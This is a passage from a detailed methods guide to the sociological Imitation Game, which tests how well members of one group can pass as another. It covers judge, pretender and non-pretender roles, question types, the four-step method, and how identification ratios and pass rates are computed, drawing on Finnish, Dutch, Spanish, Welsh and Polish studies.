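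Pretenders have an advantage in such a game. Genuine nonreligious players have to answer as the particular kind of nonreligious person they are, which may not be the kind the judge has in mind. Pretenders can guess from the question which kind the judge expects and write as that person. Arminen and Simonen conclude that the game showed that it is easier to pose as nonreligious, not that Christians have more interactional expertise than other people.

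Arminen, Segersven and Simonen (2019), in *Active and latent social groups and their interactional expertise*, turned this into a general distinction between active groups, which their members maintain, and latent groups, which are categories people happen to fall into. Active Christians meet, sing together, teach their children and have opinions about who really belongs. Nonreligious people mainly have in common that they don't practise a religion. In this view, interactional expertise helps people guard the boundary of a group as well as cross it, and members of a latent group have had no boundary to guard. Arminen and his colleagues call the greater interactional expertise of minorities "illusory".

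That verdict is too strong for the blindness games. Sighted people are clearly a latent group, since nobody joins it or holds meetings for it, but sighted judges know a great deal about seeing. They could have caught a pretender who had no idea what a person can see from the far end of a tennis court, but the blind player who answered the question about the tennis ball had some idea.

The result depends on both the judges and the pretenders. Judges succeed when the criteria they share go beyond what the pretender can reproduce. A ratio near 0 can mean that the pretenders know a lot, that the judges share few criteria, or both. The ratio alone doesn't show which, but an organiser can find out by changing one group at a time. Suppose nonreligious judges cannot spot Christian students from Helsinki. The organiser could keep the judges and bring in pretenders from a strict religious community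 that has little to do with secular life. If the judges catch these pretenders, the Helsinki students passed because of what they knew. If the judges still do no better than guessing, they share too few criteria to test anyone.

Segersven, Arminen and Simonen (2020), in *Exploring Groupness*, looked more closely at what judges use, in a Finnish game with 20 active Christians and 19 nonreligious people. They measured how accurately players distinguished members from outsiders, and found that players did so by experience, knowledge, values and language. For nurses, these might be having worked through a night with too few staff, knowing what a drug chart looks like, having views on what a good nurse would never do, and using the ward's abbreviations. Before the first game, the organiser can ask half a dozen prospective judges, separately, what an outsider would get wrong. If their answers overlap,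 the group has shared criteria. If each judge describes a different group, a low ratio will be weak evidence about the pretenders.

### Two minorities in Finland

The immersion account predicts that members of a small minority will pass as members of the majority, because they cannot avoid the majority's talk. But a minority can be surrounded by people who seldom talk to it, and the Finnish researchers chose two groups in very different positions.

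The Somalis who arrived in Finland in the 1990s were the country's largest influx of refugees at the time. By 2016 nearly 20,000 people in Finland spoke Somali, less than 1% of the population. *The Native Finns and the Finnish Somali* (2018) is a conference paper on games in Helsinki with 20 native Finns and 20 Finnish Somalis. It places Finnish Somalis at the bottom of the country's ethnic hierarchy and describes them as largely shut out of the majority's social life. In *Acculturation Among Finnish Somalis* (2023), Segersven, Arminen and Simonen used the game to study whether members of this minority are fluent in both cultures.

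For such a group, the two parts of the immersion account can lead to opposite predictions. Finnish Somalis are a tiny minority surrounded by Finnish talk, so they should pass. But if the majority keeps them at a distance, they may hear much of that talk only through school, work and television. An organiser should therefore ask how much pretenders have talked with the target group, rather than infer it from the size of their community.

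Finland's Swedish speakers are in almost the opposite position. They make up about 5% of the population, and another 2018 conference paper, *Native Finns, Finnish Somali and Finnish Swedes*, notes that they are twice as likely as the population at large to hold elite positions. They have their own institutions and intend to keep their own culture. In *Searching for lasting biculturalism*, Segersven (2024) examined whether they were fluent in two cultures as well as two languages. He found that their cultural competence was indistinguishable from that of the Finnish-speaking majority, except within the setting of one of their own institutions. Their values and experiences had merged with the majority's, but their knowledge and linguistic style still set them apart. *Searching for lasting biculturalism* ends with a pessimistic view of whether two cultures can last side by side.

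The members of a group can share a name, a language and a long history and still have few criteria for spotting an outsider. If those criteria survive mainly inside a school, a club or a workplace, the organiser should probably recruit the judges there, and should report the result as a finding about that institution.

### Choices that spoil the comparison

Many organisers will have little money and easy access to students. The researchers behind the Helsinki religion game recruited only students, through mailing lists and on the spot, and paid them in cinema tickets. In the first stage, the players were 19 to 37 years old, with an average age of 24. Christian and nonreligious students share lectures, slang and a stage of life, which is an advantage because a judge cannot spot the pretender by generation or schooling. But the pretenders probably also know the target group better than most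 outsiders would, and the judges represent a young and educated part of that group. The scores therefore apply to students, and an organiser who wants to study a whole country's Christians will need to recruit older ones too.

Mixing students with other people can be worse. In the street-crossing study by Arsal and colleagues, the sighted judges were on average 21 years old and the blind judges 56, so some of the difference between them may have come from age. The same problem arises if only the pretenders are young. A sixty-year-old judge may pick out the one respondent who writes like a twenty-year-old, and the score will then seem to show that the pretender knows little about the target group.

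Asking people to sort themselves into groups can also exclude those who don't clearly belong to one. Arminen and Simonen asked for students who felt that they were either active Christians or nonreligious, and nobody who took part seemed to have trouble choosing. They point out that people who found the division awkward may have stayed away. Occasional churchgoers and doubters would have been the hardest to classify, and leaving them out would make the groups look more distinct than they are.

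The non-pretender must also be chosen carefully. An organiser who takes the first genuine member available may spoil games if that person is unusual. For example, a nurse who has spent twenty years in an operating theatre could look like an impostor to a judge from a general ward. It is safest to match the non-pretender to the judge in kind of work or life, and to the pretender in age, education and ease of writing.

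Letting players take more than one role causes other problems. In the first stage at Helsinki, players took turns as judge, pretender and non-pretender, so 40 people could fill the 120 places in 40 games. Arsal and colleagues, discussing the Cardiff blindness experiment, warn that someone who has played as a non-pretender may use what they learned when they later act as judge. For example, a nurse who was asked a clever question about shift handovers may reuse it. The games are also not independent. A player whose odd writing always makes judges suspicious can distort several results, so counting each game as separate evidence exaggerates how much evidence there is.

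Giving each person a single role removes both problems, but the same 40 games would have needed 120 people. If there are too few people, the organiser can vary and record the order in which they take the roles, so that any learning is spread across the games. The organiser can then compare games in which the judge had already played another role with games in which the judge was new.

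## Writing the questions and running the game

There is no standard briefing for the players, because Collins and colleagues think each use of the method needs its own. An organiser has to write one from the principles behind the Cardiff games and should then keep the wording the same. When the Cardiff group ran games on religion in seven European countries, it followed local helpers' advice and recruited pretenders as "secular" in some places and as "non-Christian" in others, as Evans, Collins and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Evaluating the Imitation Game as a method for comparative research*. A Buddhist student might answer the second call but not the first, so the two kinds of session may have tested slightly different groups of people.

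### What to tell each player

The judge needs the longest briefing. In *Groups and Individuals*, Evans, Collins and colleagues (2019) describe instructions that cover the form of the questions but leave the content to the judge, who knows the group better than the researchers do. Judges should ask for reasons or explanations, because one-word answers seldom reveal much. They should not ask anything deliberately offensive, or anything that makes sense only during that session, such as a question about someone in the room.

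The judge has to think of six to eight things that people learn by living in the group. For ward nurses, "What does a drug chart record?" is a poor choice because the answer is in the textbook. "What do you do at night when you can't read the doctor's writing on a drug chart?" is better. The textbook answer is to ask the doctor, but a nurse will probably have more to say.

The briefing should also warn the judge not to look for signs of lying, such as evasions, contradictions and too much eagerness. A judge who does so may catch a well-informed pretender who is a bad actor, and the score would then measure acting. It helps to give the judge a question to keep in mind, such as "Would a nurse write this?"

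Non-pretenders should answer naturally and as themselves, which for Evans and his colleagues means describing their own experiences and views, not those of a typical member of the group. Following this instruction can make a genuine member less convincing than a pretender. Wehrens and Walters (2018) give an example in *Understanding Each Other In The Medical Encounter*, which describes games they ran at a Dutch clinic for eating disorders. Eight patients and six therapists played twelve games in an afternoon. In one game, the judge, a patient, asked what the respondents were scared of on holiday or in a new place. The genuine patient wrote that she feared feeling inferior to prettier and more confident people. The therapist posing as a patient wrote about not knowing when the meals would be, whether there would be anything she could eat, or who would be at the table. The judge took the therapist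 for the patient, reasoning that an eating disorder is mainly about control.

The therapists could draw on the stories of many patients, but the genuine patient had only her own. If an organiser tried to correct for this by telling non-pretenders to answer as a typical member would, both respondents would be imitating a typical patient, and the judge would have no genuine answer to compare with the imitation.

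Pretenders have the simplest instruction, which is to answer as if they belonged to the target group. The organiser should also decide whether they may look things up, and record the decision, because access to a search engine affects how well they can pretend.

### Playing the rounds

The judge types a question, which goes to both respondents in the same words. They answer without seeing each other's replies. The judge then reads both answers together, guesses which respondent is the pretender, gives a confidence level and types a reason. At the clinic the levels ran from 1, for little or no idea, to 4, for pretty sure. Judges have to choose even when in doubt, but the organiser later counts a choice made at level 1 or 2 as undecided.

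The judge then writes the next question, which may follow up an earlier answer. If X says that she looks longest at the patient the day nurse called fine, the judge can ask both respondents why anyone would do that. The genuine nurse should find this easy to answer, whether or not the remark was hers. After the last round, the judge makes the same three entries for the whole dialogue.

The entries for each round let the organiser see which question changed the judge's mind, which a final verdict alone would not show. They also record the judge's reasons while they are fresh. A judge who settles on Y in the second round may read everything Y writes afterwards in that light and, by the end, no longer remember what led to the choice.

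### Five kinds of question

Collins and colleagues sort questions into five types that apply to any target group. The examples here are invented ones for ward nurses.

| Type | What it asks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Biographical | A story or detail from the respondent's own life | Tell me about a handover that went badly. |
| Preference | Likes and dislikes | Which shift do you like least, and what's wrong with it? |
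| Opinion | A view on an issue, a person or a situation | Should families be able to visit at any hour? Why? |
| Knowledge | Facts, or an understanding of terms that the question leaves unexplained | What changes on a shift when half the staff are bank? |
| Situational | What the respondent would do, or advise, in an imagined case | A daughter asks what the scan showed, and no doctor has spoken to her yet. What do you say? |

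A biographical question tests whether the respondent knows what an ordinary incident in the group looks like and which parts of it are worth telling. Pretenders have to invent an incident and may get wrong what usually happens, as the Helsinki student did with the church youth evening. But real members' experiences vary, so a judge may reject a true story because nothing like it has happened on their own ward.

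Preference questions are even weaker if they don't ask for reasons, since every shift has some nurse who likes it. They work when members share reasons, even if their tastes differ. A nurse who loves nights and one who hates them will probably both mention that the managers aren't there.

Opinion questions show what the group argues about and which positions a member can hold without causing surprise. They are also the most likely to penalize dissent. The AIDS activists whom Plaisance and Kennedy had in mind might have lost a game on such questions despite understanding the researchers well.

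Knowledge questions quickly catch a pretender who hasn't prepared, but they may not catch one who has read the textbook. They work better when the judge uses the group's jargon without explaining it, because an outsider may not notice that a word is jargon. In British hospitals, for example, "bank" nurses are temporary staff from the hospital's own pool, but a pretender who has never heard the term may assume it has to do with money. Genuine members can also fail knowledge questions.

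A situational question asks for a decision, so the respondent has to know how members weigh one consideration against another. At the clinic, a therapist acting as judge described a client who was severely underweight and needed to go into hospital but refused. The genuine therapist wrote that there was no point in forcing the matter unless the client's life was in immediate danger, and that she would accept the client's wish and work on agreed goals from week to week. The patient posing as a therapist would have involved the client's family and friends, refused to accept the client's wishes and, if necessary, said that hospital was the only option. The judge recognised this at once as what a therapist should not do, though an outsider would probably think it the more responsible answer.

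Situational questions were nevertheless the rarest type when Collins and colleagues counted the questions that gay men wrote for straight pretenders. They made up 10% of 92 questions in Cardiff and 6% of 122 in Wrocław, Poland. Biographical questions made up 32% in Cardiff and 59% in Wrocław, while preference and knowledge questions each made up about a third in Cardiff and about a sixth in Wrocław. Many questions fell under more than one type, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Coming out was the topic of 6% of the Cardiff questions and 18% of the Wrocław ones.

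Collins and colleagues suggest that the Polish men defined themselves by their personal history and the Cardiff men by their choices. This is plausible, but only 17 gay students took part in the live games in Wrocław and 12 in Cardiff, a small sample for comparing two countries. The question counts do show why the researchers let the judges choose the mix of questions, since requiring two of each type would have removed the difference.

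The mix of questions also depends on whether judges write alone or in a team. In the gender games, Evans and colleagues found that teams asked a larger share of knowledge questions and a smaller share of personal ones. A team whose members discover they have different hobbies may conclude that a question about hobbies won't expose anybody. Teams also write questions that pretenders find harder, but they avoid private subjects. Women writing alone asked about one-night stands and masturbation, while teams of women did not. Evans and his colleagues think the students were unwilling to raise such things in front of near strangers. Outsiders may know least about these subjects, so an organiser who uses teams could let each member write a few questions privately first, then pool them without names.

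### How players give themselves away by the wrong route

A judge can be right for reasons that have nothing to do with the target group. The most common clues are probably spelling and style, answer length, typing speed, and personal facts that the judge can check.

**Spelling and style.** *The Iterative Survey Adaptation of The Imitation Game* (Cosgrove, 2024) considers a game between teachers and their young pupils. The judge could tell them apart by grammar alone. Differences between adults are smaller, but Wehrens and Walters also wondered how much a player's writing skill had influenced their judges.

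Turing's go-between removes some of these clues. In Collins's physics game, and in a study by Evans and Crocker of how well dietitians understand their patients, all messages went by email through a "postman", who took off anything that identified the sender and kept track of who was who. Cosgrove reports that this method was slow and rather burdensome for the researchers, and worried that it invited mistakes. If the postman sends X's answer under Y's name even once, a correct verdict can become a wrong one without anybody noticing.

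A postman who passes on messages word for word leaves the spelling and tone unchanged. Light editing can deal with these, and the organisers of the physics game did edit the dialogues. But editing slows a live game and can remove evidence. In the invented game, the real nurse wrote that "he doesn't look right" won't get anyone out of bed at three in the morning. An editor who changed this to "vague concerns may not persuade a doctor to attend" would have deleted much of what convinced the judge. Whether a feature of style is a leak depends on the target group. Nurses learn ward slang from other nurses, so it should stay, but an editor can correct missing capitals, which have nothing to do with nursing. The editor should follow written rules, apply them to both respondents and, if possible, not know which is which.

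**Length.** A judge may think that the respondent who writes more is trying harder, or that the one who writes less knows less. Length can also matter for a better reason, because a longer answer has room for mixed feelings. At the clinic, a patient acting as judge asked how the respondents felt when they gained weight during treatment. The genuine patient replied with an exclamation and five negative adjectives. The therapist wrote that her feelings went up and down, and that she was sometimes happy to be beating the disorder but mostly afraid the gain wouldn't stop. The judge recognized this mixture of feelings and took the therapist for the genuine patient.

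The simplest remedy is to ask both respondents for, say, two to four sentences. The organiser can give a language model the same limits when it plays the pretender. A fixed range makes some genuine answers less natural, since people who have lived with something for years often have little to say about it. A real member who pads an answer to reach a second sentence may sound false. But very short answers give the judge almost no evidence.

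Cosgrove met a related problem in a study of maths anxiety among primary school teachers in Wales. She drew the pairs of answers at random, and when one draw paired "not very" with "not confident", she replaced one of the answers to give the judges something to compare. That was reasonable in her study, which looked for questions that could tell anxious teachers from the rest. In a game that measures how well pretenders do, the organiser should keep such pairs, because a pretender who gives nearly the same answer as a genuine member has succeeded.

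**Speed.** If the judge can watch answers arrive, a pause may look like a sign of invention, but it may equally come from a slow typist or a nurse trying to remember a particular night. The software at the clinic sent both answers to the judge at the same moment, so the judge could not tell who had taken longer. A go-between can do the same by holding the first answer until the second arrives. The only drawback is that the game takes much longer, because the slower player sets the pace of every round.

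**Checkable facts.** Players who come from one university or one hospital may know each other. A judge who asks for the name of the ward sister on the fourth floor can check the reply, but the question tests knowledge of the staff, not of nursing. The organiser can ban questions about names, places, dates and anyone present. The software for the larger Cardiff games also prints a seating plan that keeps players in the same games well apart. Every ban also excludes some good questions. The blindness games allowed only questions about adult life, so judges could not ask about childhood, which a sighted judge might have found a rich subject.

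An organiser can deal with some irrelevant clues after the game instead of banning them beforehand. By reading the judges' reasons, the organiser can see which judges relied on spelling or on a name they recognised, and can report the score with and without those games.

### Three games at once

Players in a live game spend long stretches waiting, so Collins and colleagues use software that gives each player three games at the same time. Suppose the two groups are nurses and teachers. A nurse judges one game, in which a teacher poses as a nurse. In the second, she answers as herself, and another nurse is the judge. In the third, she poses as a teacher, and a teacher is the judge. The program switches her between the roles, so she can write answers as a pretender while she waits for answers as a judge. She plays with six different people across the three games.

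The two groups have to be the same size. A game with a nurse as judge needs two nurses and a teacher, and a game with a teacher as judge needs two teachers and a nurse, so running both takes three people from each group. The organiser gets two sets of results from one session, one with a nurse judging and one with a teacher judging.

This format is demanding for players, who have to answer as themselves in one window and pretend to be someone else in the next. Recruitment is also difficult, because a player who doesn't turn up leaves a gap in three games, and a session needs as many members of the rarer group as of the common one.

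Martin Hall, at the University of Southampton, wrote the software. According to Cardiff University's *The Imitation Game* (2016), anyone who wanted to use it then had to ask Collins or Evans for a password. An organiser without such software can still run a few single games with email and a postman.

### The four-step method

For larger numbers, Collins and colleagues split the game into parts that different people play at different times.

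1. **Live games.** A few dozen players take part in simultaneous games like those just described. The organiser keeps the questions and the non-pretenders' answers. Each judge's list of questions is a question set. Someone who speaks the players' language reads all of them and discards any question, or occasionally a whole set, that breaks the instructions.
2. **New pretenders.** About 200 people from outside the target group answer the questions in an online survey. Each answers one question set, so every set collects about ten pretenders.
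3. **Assembly.** Software joins each new pretender's answers to the questions and to the genuine answers from the live game. The result is about 200 dialogues.
4. **New judges.** About 50 members of the target group, none of whom took part in the live games, each read a batch of eight dialogues and give a choice, a confidence level and a reason. Two judges read each dialogue.

Fifty judges read eight dialogues each, which makes 400 readings, or two for each of the 200 dialogues. Only these readings count towards the score. The software stores the live judges' verdicts and the live pretenders' answers, but the researchers leave them out of the statistics.

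The method needs fewer of the people who are hardest to find. In the Cardiff games on sexuality, 12 gay men played in the live games and 40 others judged later, so 52 gay men were enough to test 201 straight pretenders. Simultaneous live games would have needed at least 201 gay men, because each player judges only one game. The pretenders, who came from the larger group, could take part online whenever it suited them.

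The four-step method does not allow follow-up questions. A live judge who finds an answer odd can press the point in the next round, but a judge in the last step can only read the existing dialogue, including questions that somebody else wrote for reasons the judge has to work out. A question that depends on an earlier reply, such as "Why would you look longest at that one?", makes no sense to a new pretender who never saw the reply, so the organiser has to remove it. The most searching questions in a live game may be of this kind. Judges in the last step also see the whole dialogue at once, while live judges see it one round at a time. For both reasons, an organiser should not compare scores from live games with scores from the four-step method.

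The organiser cannot see online pretenders, who can take an hour over an answer, phone a nurse they know or ask a chatbot. To prevent this, the organiser has to bring them into a supervised room, which gives up some of the convenience of running the game online.

Reusing answers creates another weakness. If the non-pretender in a live game was an unusual nurse, her answers appear in about ten dialogues instead of one. The risk grows when few question sets survive. Collins and colleagues say that checking very rarely removes more than one set, but by Evans and colleagues' figures, only 6 sets from 27 live religion games in Palermo went on to the next step. Some 189 pretenders answered them, more than thirty to a set. The Palermo result therefore depends on the questions of six judges and the answers of six non-pretenders, however many pretenders took part.

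A batch of eight dialogues needs eight different question sets. Two dialogues from the same set contain identical genuine answers, so a judge who reads both will immediately recognize the genuine respondent by the repeated answers.

Cosgrove's study shows how to run the game with even less money. She turned it into a web survey, issued in five successive versions, so teachers could take part at different times. Teachers who said they were anxious about maths read a question from an earlier round with two answers and judged which was genuine. They then answered other questions as themselves and wrote a new question for a later round. Teachers who were not anxious answered as if they were. In all, 278 teachers answered at least one question, and 58 of them said they were anxious. The judges never saw the answers to their own questions, so they could not ask follow-up questions or find out whether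 their questions had worked. Writing a question took the teachers longer than any other task, and when Cosgrove put it early in the survey, more of them gave up there than anywhere else.

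## Scoring the game and reading the judges' reasons

After the games, the organiser has a list of right, wrong and undecided verdicts and wants to summarise them in a number to compare sessions. The Cardiff researchers use two such numbers, the identification ratio and the pass rate. Both come from the same counts, and when one goes up the other goes down.

### From verdicts to a score

The **identification ratio** (IR) is the number of right guesses minus the number of wrong guesses, divided by the total number of judgements, including undecided ones. The **pass rate** is 1 minus the IR, written as a percentage.

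IR = (right − wrong) ÷ (right + wrong + undecided)

pass rate = 1 − IR

The identification ratio and the pass rate both use only each judge's final verdict on the whole dialogue. Collins and colleagues ran games on gender with students at the University of Granada in Spain, and in one batch men tried to spot a woman posing as a man. Of their 203 judgements, 82 were right, 49 were wrong and 72 were undecided. The identification ratio is (82 − 49) / 203 = 0.16, so the pass rate is 84%.

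Another way to calculate the pass rate is to give two points for each wrong verdict, one for each undecided verdict and none for a right one, then divide the total by the number of judgements. In Granada, wrong verdicts gave 98 points and undecided verdicts gave 72, and the total of 170 divided by 203 judgements is again 84%. An undecided verdict therefore raises the pass rate half as much as a wrong one.

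A pass rate can exceed 100%. When nine gravitational-wave physicists compared Collins's answers with those of a real physicist, seven could not decide and two took Collins for the physicist. Nobody was right, so the ratio is −2 divided by 9, or −0.22, and the pass rate is 122%. The excess over 100% comes entirely from those two verdicts and does not show that Collins is more of a physicist than the physicist.

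### What a pass rate of 86% means

If every judge reaches a verdict, the pass rate is twice the share of judges whom the pretenders fooled. Collins gives pass rates of 86% for blind people posing as sighted and 13% for sighted people posing as blind. On that basis, a pass rate of 86% means that 57 judges in 100 were right and 43 were wrong. Even a perfect pretender can expect to fool only about half the judges, because a judge who has to guess will still be right half the time.

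Studies of language models often report the **win rate** instead, which is the share of games in which the judge picks the pretender as the genuine one. When nobody is undecided, every game that the pretender doesn't win is a right verdict, so the conversion is simple:

IR = 1 − 2 × win rate

The pass rate is then twice the win rate.

| Verdicts in 100 games, nobody undecided | IR | Pass rate | Win rate |
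|---|---|---|---|
| 100 right, 0 wrong | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| 93 right, 7 wrong | 0.86 | 14% | 7% |
| 75 right, 25 wrong | 0.50 | 50% | 25% |
| 70 right, 30 wrong | 0.40 | 60% | 30% |
| 57 right, 43 wrong | 0.14 | 86% | 43% |
| 50 right, 50 wrong | 0.00 | 100% | 50% |
| 40 right, 60 wrong | −0.20 | 120% | 60% |

The row with 70 right verdicts corresponds to Turing's forecast for the year 2000 and gives a pass rate of 60%. A pass rate of 50% means that judges were right three times in four, not that they were guessing.

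Even specialists may have mixed up the two scales. In the blindness games the ratios were 0.13 for blind pretenders and 0.86 for sighted ones, which give pass rates of 87% and 14%, yet Collins and, in a separate paper, Collins and colleagues print 86% and 13%. The difference may be due to rounding, or somebody may have copied the ratios as pass rates and assigned them to the opposite groups. That mistake would change each pass rate by only one percentage point here, because the two ratios happen to add up to almost 1. With ratios of 0.33 and 0.05, as in the colour-blindness games, it would turn pass rates of 67% and 95% into 5% and 33%.

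The conversion also works for papers that report how often judges were right. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) had a language model imitate one of the researchers, using ten years of that person's messages, and asked friends and colleagues which respondent was the real person. They chose correctly in 13 of 20 rounds. The judges had to choose, so the model's win rate is 35%, the ratio 0.30 and the pass rate 70%, though 20 rounds are too few to rule out luck.

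When some judges are undecided, the win rate is lower than half the pass rate. The Granada men picked the wrong person in 49 of 203 judgements, a win rate of 24%, while half the pass rate of 84% is 42%. The win rate would have been 42% if the 72 undecided men had guessed and half of them had guessed wrong.

### Judges who cannot decide

An undecided verdict is usually a low-confidence choice that the organiser has recoded. In the Helsinki games on religion, Arminen and Simonen used a scale on which 1 meant unsure, 2 more unsure than sure, 3 more sure than unsure and 4 sure. With that wording, it is reasonable to count both 1 and 2 as undecided, as the organisers did at the Dutch eating-disorder clinic. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026), in which judges in Finland had to tell a person from a language model, counted only 1 as undecided.

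The choice affects the score. Suppose nurses give 100 verdicts, with 50 right and 15 wrong at levels 3 and 4, 13 right and 7 wrong at level 2, and 8 right and 7 wrong at level 1.

| How the organiser treats weak verdicts | Right | Wrong | Undecided | IR | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts every choice | 71 | 29 | 0 | 0.42 | 58% |
| Level 1 becomes undecided | 63 | 22 | 15 | 0.41 | 59% |
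| Levels 1 and 2 become undecided | 50 | 15 | 35 | 0.35 | 65% |
| Discards levels 1 and 2 altogether | 50 | 15 | – | 0.54 | 46% |

The last row leaves undecided verdicts out of the denominator, contrary to the definition. An organiser used to leaving out missing answers could easily make this mistake. In the Granada batch, it would lower the pass rate from 84% to 75%.

Collins and colleagues defend the formula by arguing that hesitant judges do not distort it. When judges answer "don't know" instead of guessing, the pass rate stays the same as long as equal numbers of those guesses would have been right and wrong. This matters to them because they want to compare countries, and they expect some populations to be more hesitant than others.

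The condition holds if judges know nothing, because their weak guesses then split evenly and counting them as undecided doesn't change the ratio. But suppose that judges in two countries are equally perceptive and would be right 80 times in 100 if they had to choose. In one country they all choose, and the ratio is 0.60. In the other, half the judges hold back, whether or not they would have been right, which leaves 40 right, 10 wrong and 50 undecided. The ratio there is 0.30, so the pass rate is 70% instead of 40% only because the judges were less willing to commit themselves. The remedy is to record a forced choice as well as the judge's confidence, and to publish the score both ways.

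A finer scale helps too. Wellyanto and colleagues gave judges a slider from 0 to 100, initially set at 50, and the screen restated the chosen value as the probability that the judge had picked the right person. This lets researchers check whether judges who say 80 are right about 80% of the time, which they can't do with a rating like "more sure than unsure". The scale could run from 50 to 100, though, because with two respondents, a judge who gives the chosen one a 30% chance should have chosen the other.

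An identification ratio of 0 is more ambiguous than any other score. The ratio is 0 if 40 judges are all undecided, but also if 20 are certain and right and 20 are certain and wrong. The physicists who read Collins's answers came close to the first case. The Finnish judges came close to the second: in 36 games, 17 final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, a ratio of 0.03. Undecided judges probably found nothing in the answers to tell the players apart, whereas evenly split judges found plenty of apparent differences, which led half of them to the wrong person. Organisers should therefore always report the numbers of right, wrong and undecided verdicts alongside the ratio.

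### Scoring each turn

Segersven and colleagues introduced the **sequential identification ratio**, which applies the same formula to the judge's guess after each turn (one question and its two answers) of a live game instead of to the final verdict. In the invented game between two nurses, the judge leant weakly towards the right person after the first question and was sure after the second. If the weak guess counts as undecided, the judge was right on one of two turns, so the sequential ratio is 0.5, while the final ratio is 1.

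Some judges ask many more questions than others. In the Finnish games the number ranged from 3 to 13, with an average of about 5. If the organiser pools all the turns, a judge who asks 13 questions counts for more than four judges who ask 3 each. Segersven and Henttonen therefore calculated a sequential ratio for each judge and averaged those. The average was −0.03, compared with −0.02 for all 178 turns pooled, so the choice of method made little difference in their case.

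In their counts, 24% of the judgements on single turns were undecided, compared with 8% at the end. The judges had become more willing to commit but no more accurate, which the final verdicts alone could not show. An organiser who sees this should check whether judges are settling on a respondent early and then defending that choice.

For the same reason, turns are not separate pieces of evidence, and the sequential ratio adds little weight to a result.

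The four-step method gives no sequential ratio as it stands, because its judges read each dialogue whole and reach one verdict. Collins and colleagues leave open whether those judges should decide question by question. Cosgrove's survey of Welsh teachers presented one question at a time, so she could score each question. After the last version of the survey, she showed all the questions, each with its two answers, to new judges who were anxious about maths, and added their verdicts to the earlier ones. One judge may pick the right answer to a question by luck, but if most of a dozen judges pick it, the question probably touches on something that anxious teachers share and others don't.

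### The Granada games

Collins and colleagues went to Granada to test whether the score would change if small groups wrote the questions instead of single players. They chose gender as the topic because the plan needed about 800 people, and men and women are easy to find.

In the live stage, 40 students played alone and another 80 played in 20 groups of four. The groups discussed their questions, and the genuine answers also came from groups. After checking, the researchers had 54 usable question sets, 37 from individuals and 17 from groups. A new sample of 537 students then posed as the opposite sex, each answering one question set. The researchers assigned the sets in rotation so that each went to about the same number of pretenders. Then 130 new judges read eight to ten dialogues each, some built on questions from individuals and some on questions from groups. These pretenders and judges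 all worked alone.

Six months later the researchers came back and repeated the group version with new players throughout.

| Who wrote the questions | Judges | Right | Wrong | Undecided | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Women | 81 | 30 | 56 | 68% |
| Individuals | Men | 82 | 49 | 72 | 84% |
| Groups | Women | 59 | 7 | 15 | 36% |
| Groups | Men | 51 | 15 | 19 | 57% |
| Groups, second round | Women | 86 | 12 | 27 | 41% |
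| Groups, second round | Men | 64 | 19 | 29 | 60% |

Two judges read each dialogue, and the first-round counts are averages of their verdicts. This may be why two of the printed rates, 68% and 57%, are about a point lower than the rates calculated from the counts.

When questions came from groups instead of individuals, the pass rate of men posing as women fell from 68% to 36%, and that of women posing as men fell from 84% to 57%. The rates were again lower in the second round, with different students, at 41% and 60%. The drop was too large to attribute to chance for either sex. Judges also left fewer verdicts undecided, about a fifth to a quarter on groups' questions compared with about a third on individuals' questions.

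Only the material from the live stage can explain the change, because nothing else differed between the two kinds of dialogue. The pretenders came from one pool of students, and rotation decided whose questions each of them answered, so the men who scored 68% knew as much about women as the men who scored 36%. Each judge read dialogues of both kinds.

Evans and colleagues, who ran a similar comparison in Britain, had several reasons to expect the drop. A team of questioners can reject questions that would not distinguish men from women. Its opponents pool their knowledge, which pushes the questioners to think harder about the next question. Non-pretenders who must agree on one answer leave out experiences that only one of them has had, and team members correct one another when somebody misreads the instructions.

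The Granada design cannot separate these reasons, because the better questions and the more typical genuine answers were introduced together. An organiser could separate them by having single non-pretenders answer the questions that groups wrote. If the pass rate stays low, the questions were responsible.

The Cardiff table gave identification ratios of only 0.16 and 0.10 for gender, which made it look as though men and women could easily pass as each other. The Granada groups produced ratios of 0.64 and 0.43. Some of the gap may come from the country and the four-step method, but the single-player games in Granada used the same method and produced ratios of only 0.32 and 0.16. Much of the apparent mutual understanding between men and women may have been due to weak questioning.

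Collins and colleagues conclude that meaningful comparisons need similar protocols. Before comparing two scores, the organiser should check at least whether individuals or groups wrote the questions, whether the judges saw live games or finished dialogues, how the researchers counted weak guesses, and whether the pretenders could look things up. Ward clerks who pass 60% of the time against a group's questions may know more about nursing than those who pass 80% of the time against one nurse's questions.

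### Similar scores in Cardiff and Wrocław

Two scores can mean different things even when the protocol is the same. In 2013 Collins and colleagues ran the four-step method with straight men posing as gay men at universities in Cardiff and in Wrocław, Poland, with individual players writing the questions in both places. The researchers expected a higher pass rate in Cardiff because attitudes to homosexuality in the two countries differ so much. The pass rate was 65% among 201 straight pretenders in Cardiff and 58% among 221 in Wrocław, with 40 gay judges in each city. The difference was well within what chance would produce.

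The questions the men asked are evidence against concluding from this result alone that public attitudes make little difference to how well straight men understand gay men. The men in Cardiff asked about sex in 23% of their questions, compared with 7% in Wrocław. They also asked less often for life stories and more often about tastes and facts.

The straight men in Cardiff and Wrocław passed fairly often, and at about the same rate, but they answered different questions. Nobody knows how either group would have done on the other's. The researchers suggest using the Cardiff questions in Wrocław to see whether the pass rate changes. This would be worth doing, but the judges and the men giving genuine answers would have to be Polish, and gay men in Wrocław might disagree among themselves about questions that mattered in Cardiff. A higher pass rate could then mean that the pretenders knew more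 than expected, or that the Cardiff questions gave the judges less evidence.

Collins and colleagues connect this to what Collins calls the experimenter's regress. A researcher tests an instrument by checking whether it gives the right reading, but when the quantity is new, the only way to learn the right reading is to use the instrument. Nobody had an independent figure for how well Polish students understand gay men, so the researchers could not tell whether 58% was a surprising discovery or a sign that something had gone wrong, such as an unrepresentative city or a poor set of questions.

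The same difficulty applies to a result Collins mentions from South Africa, where white people seemed to understand black people much better than black people understood white people. Researchers had argued the opposite about the United States, and Collins wondered whether changing power relations might explain it. Evans and colleagues point out that pass rates also rise when members of a group differ widely, because more answers are believable and an outsider is more likely to give one of them. An organiser has to read the answers and see how varied the genuine ones are before treating a difference in pass rates as a difference in understanding.

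### What the questions and reasons add

The 2019 study by Evans and colleagues contains the fullest example of such reading. British undergraduates played 84 live games on gender, 36 of them in teams of two or three, and asked 636 questions. The researchers sorted these into 97 topics and then into 11 themes. Women asked about the body roughly twice as often as men, and men asked about sex roughly twice as often as women. Leisure was the biggest theme, and men asked about it more than women.

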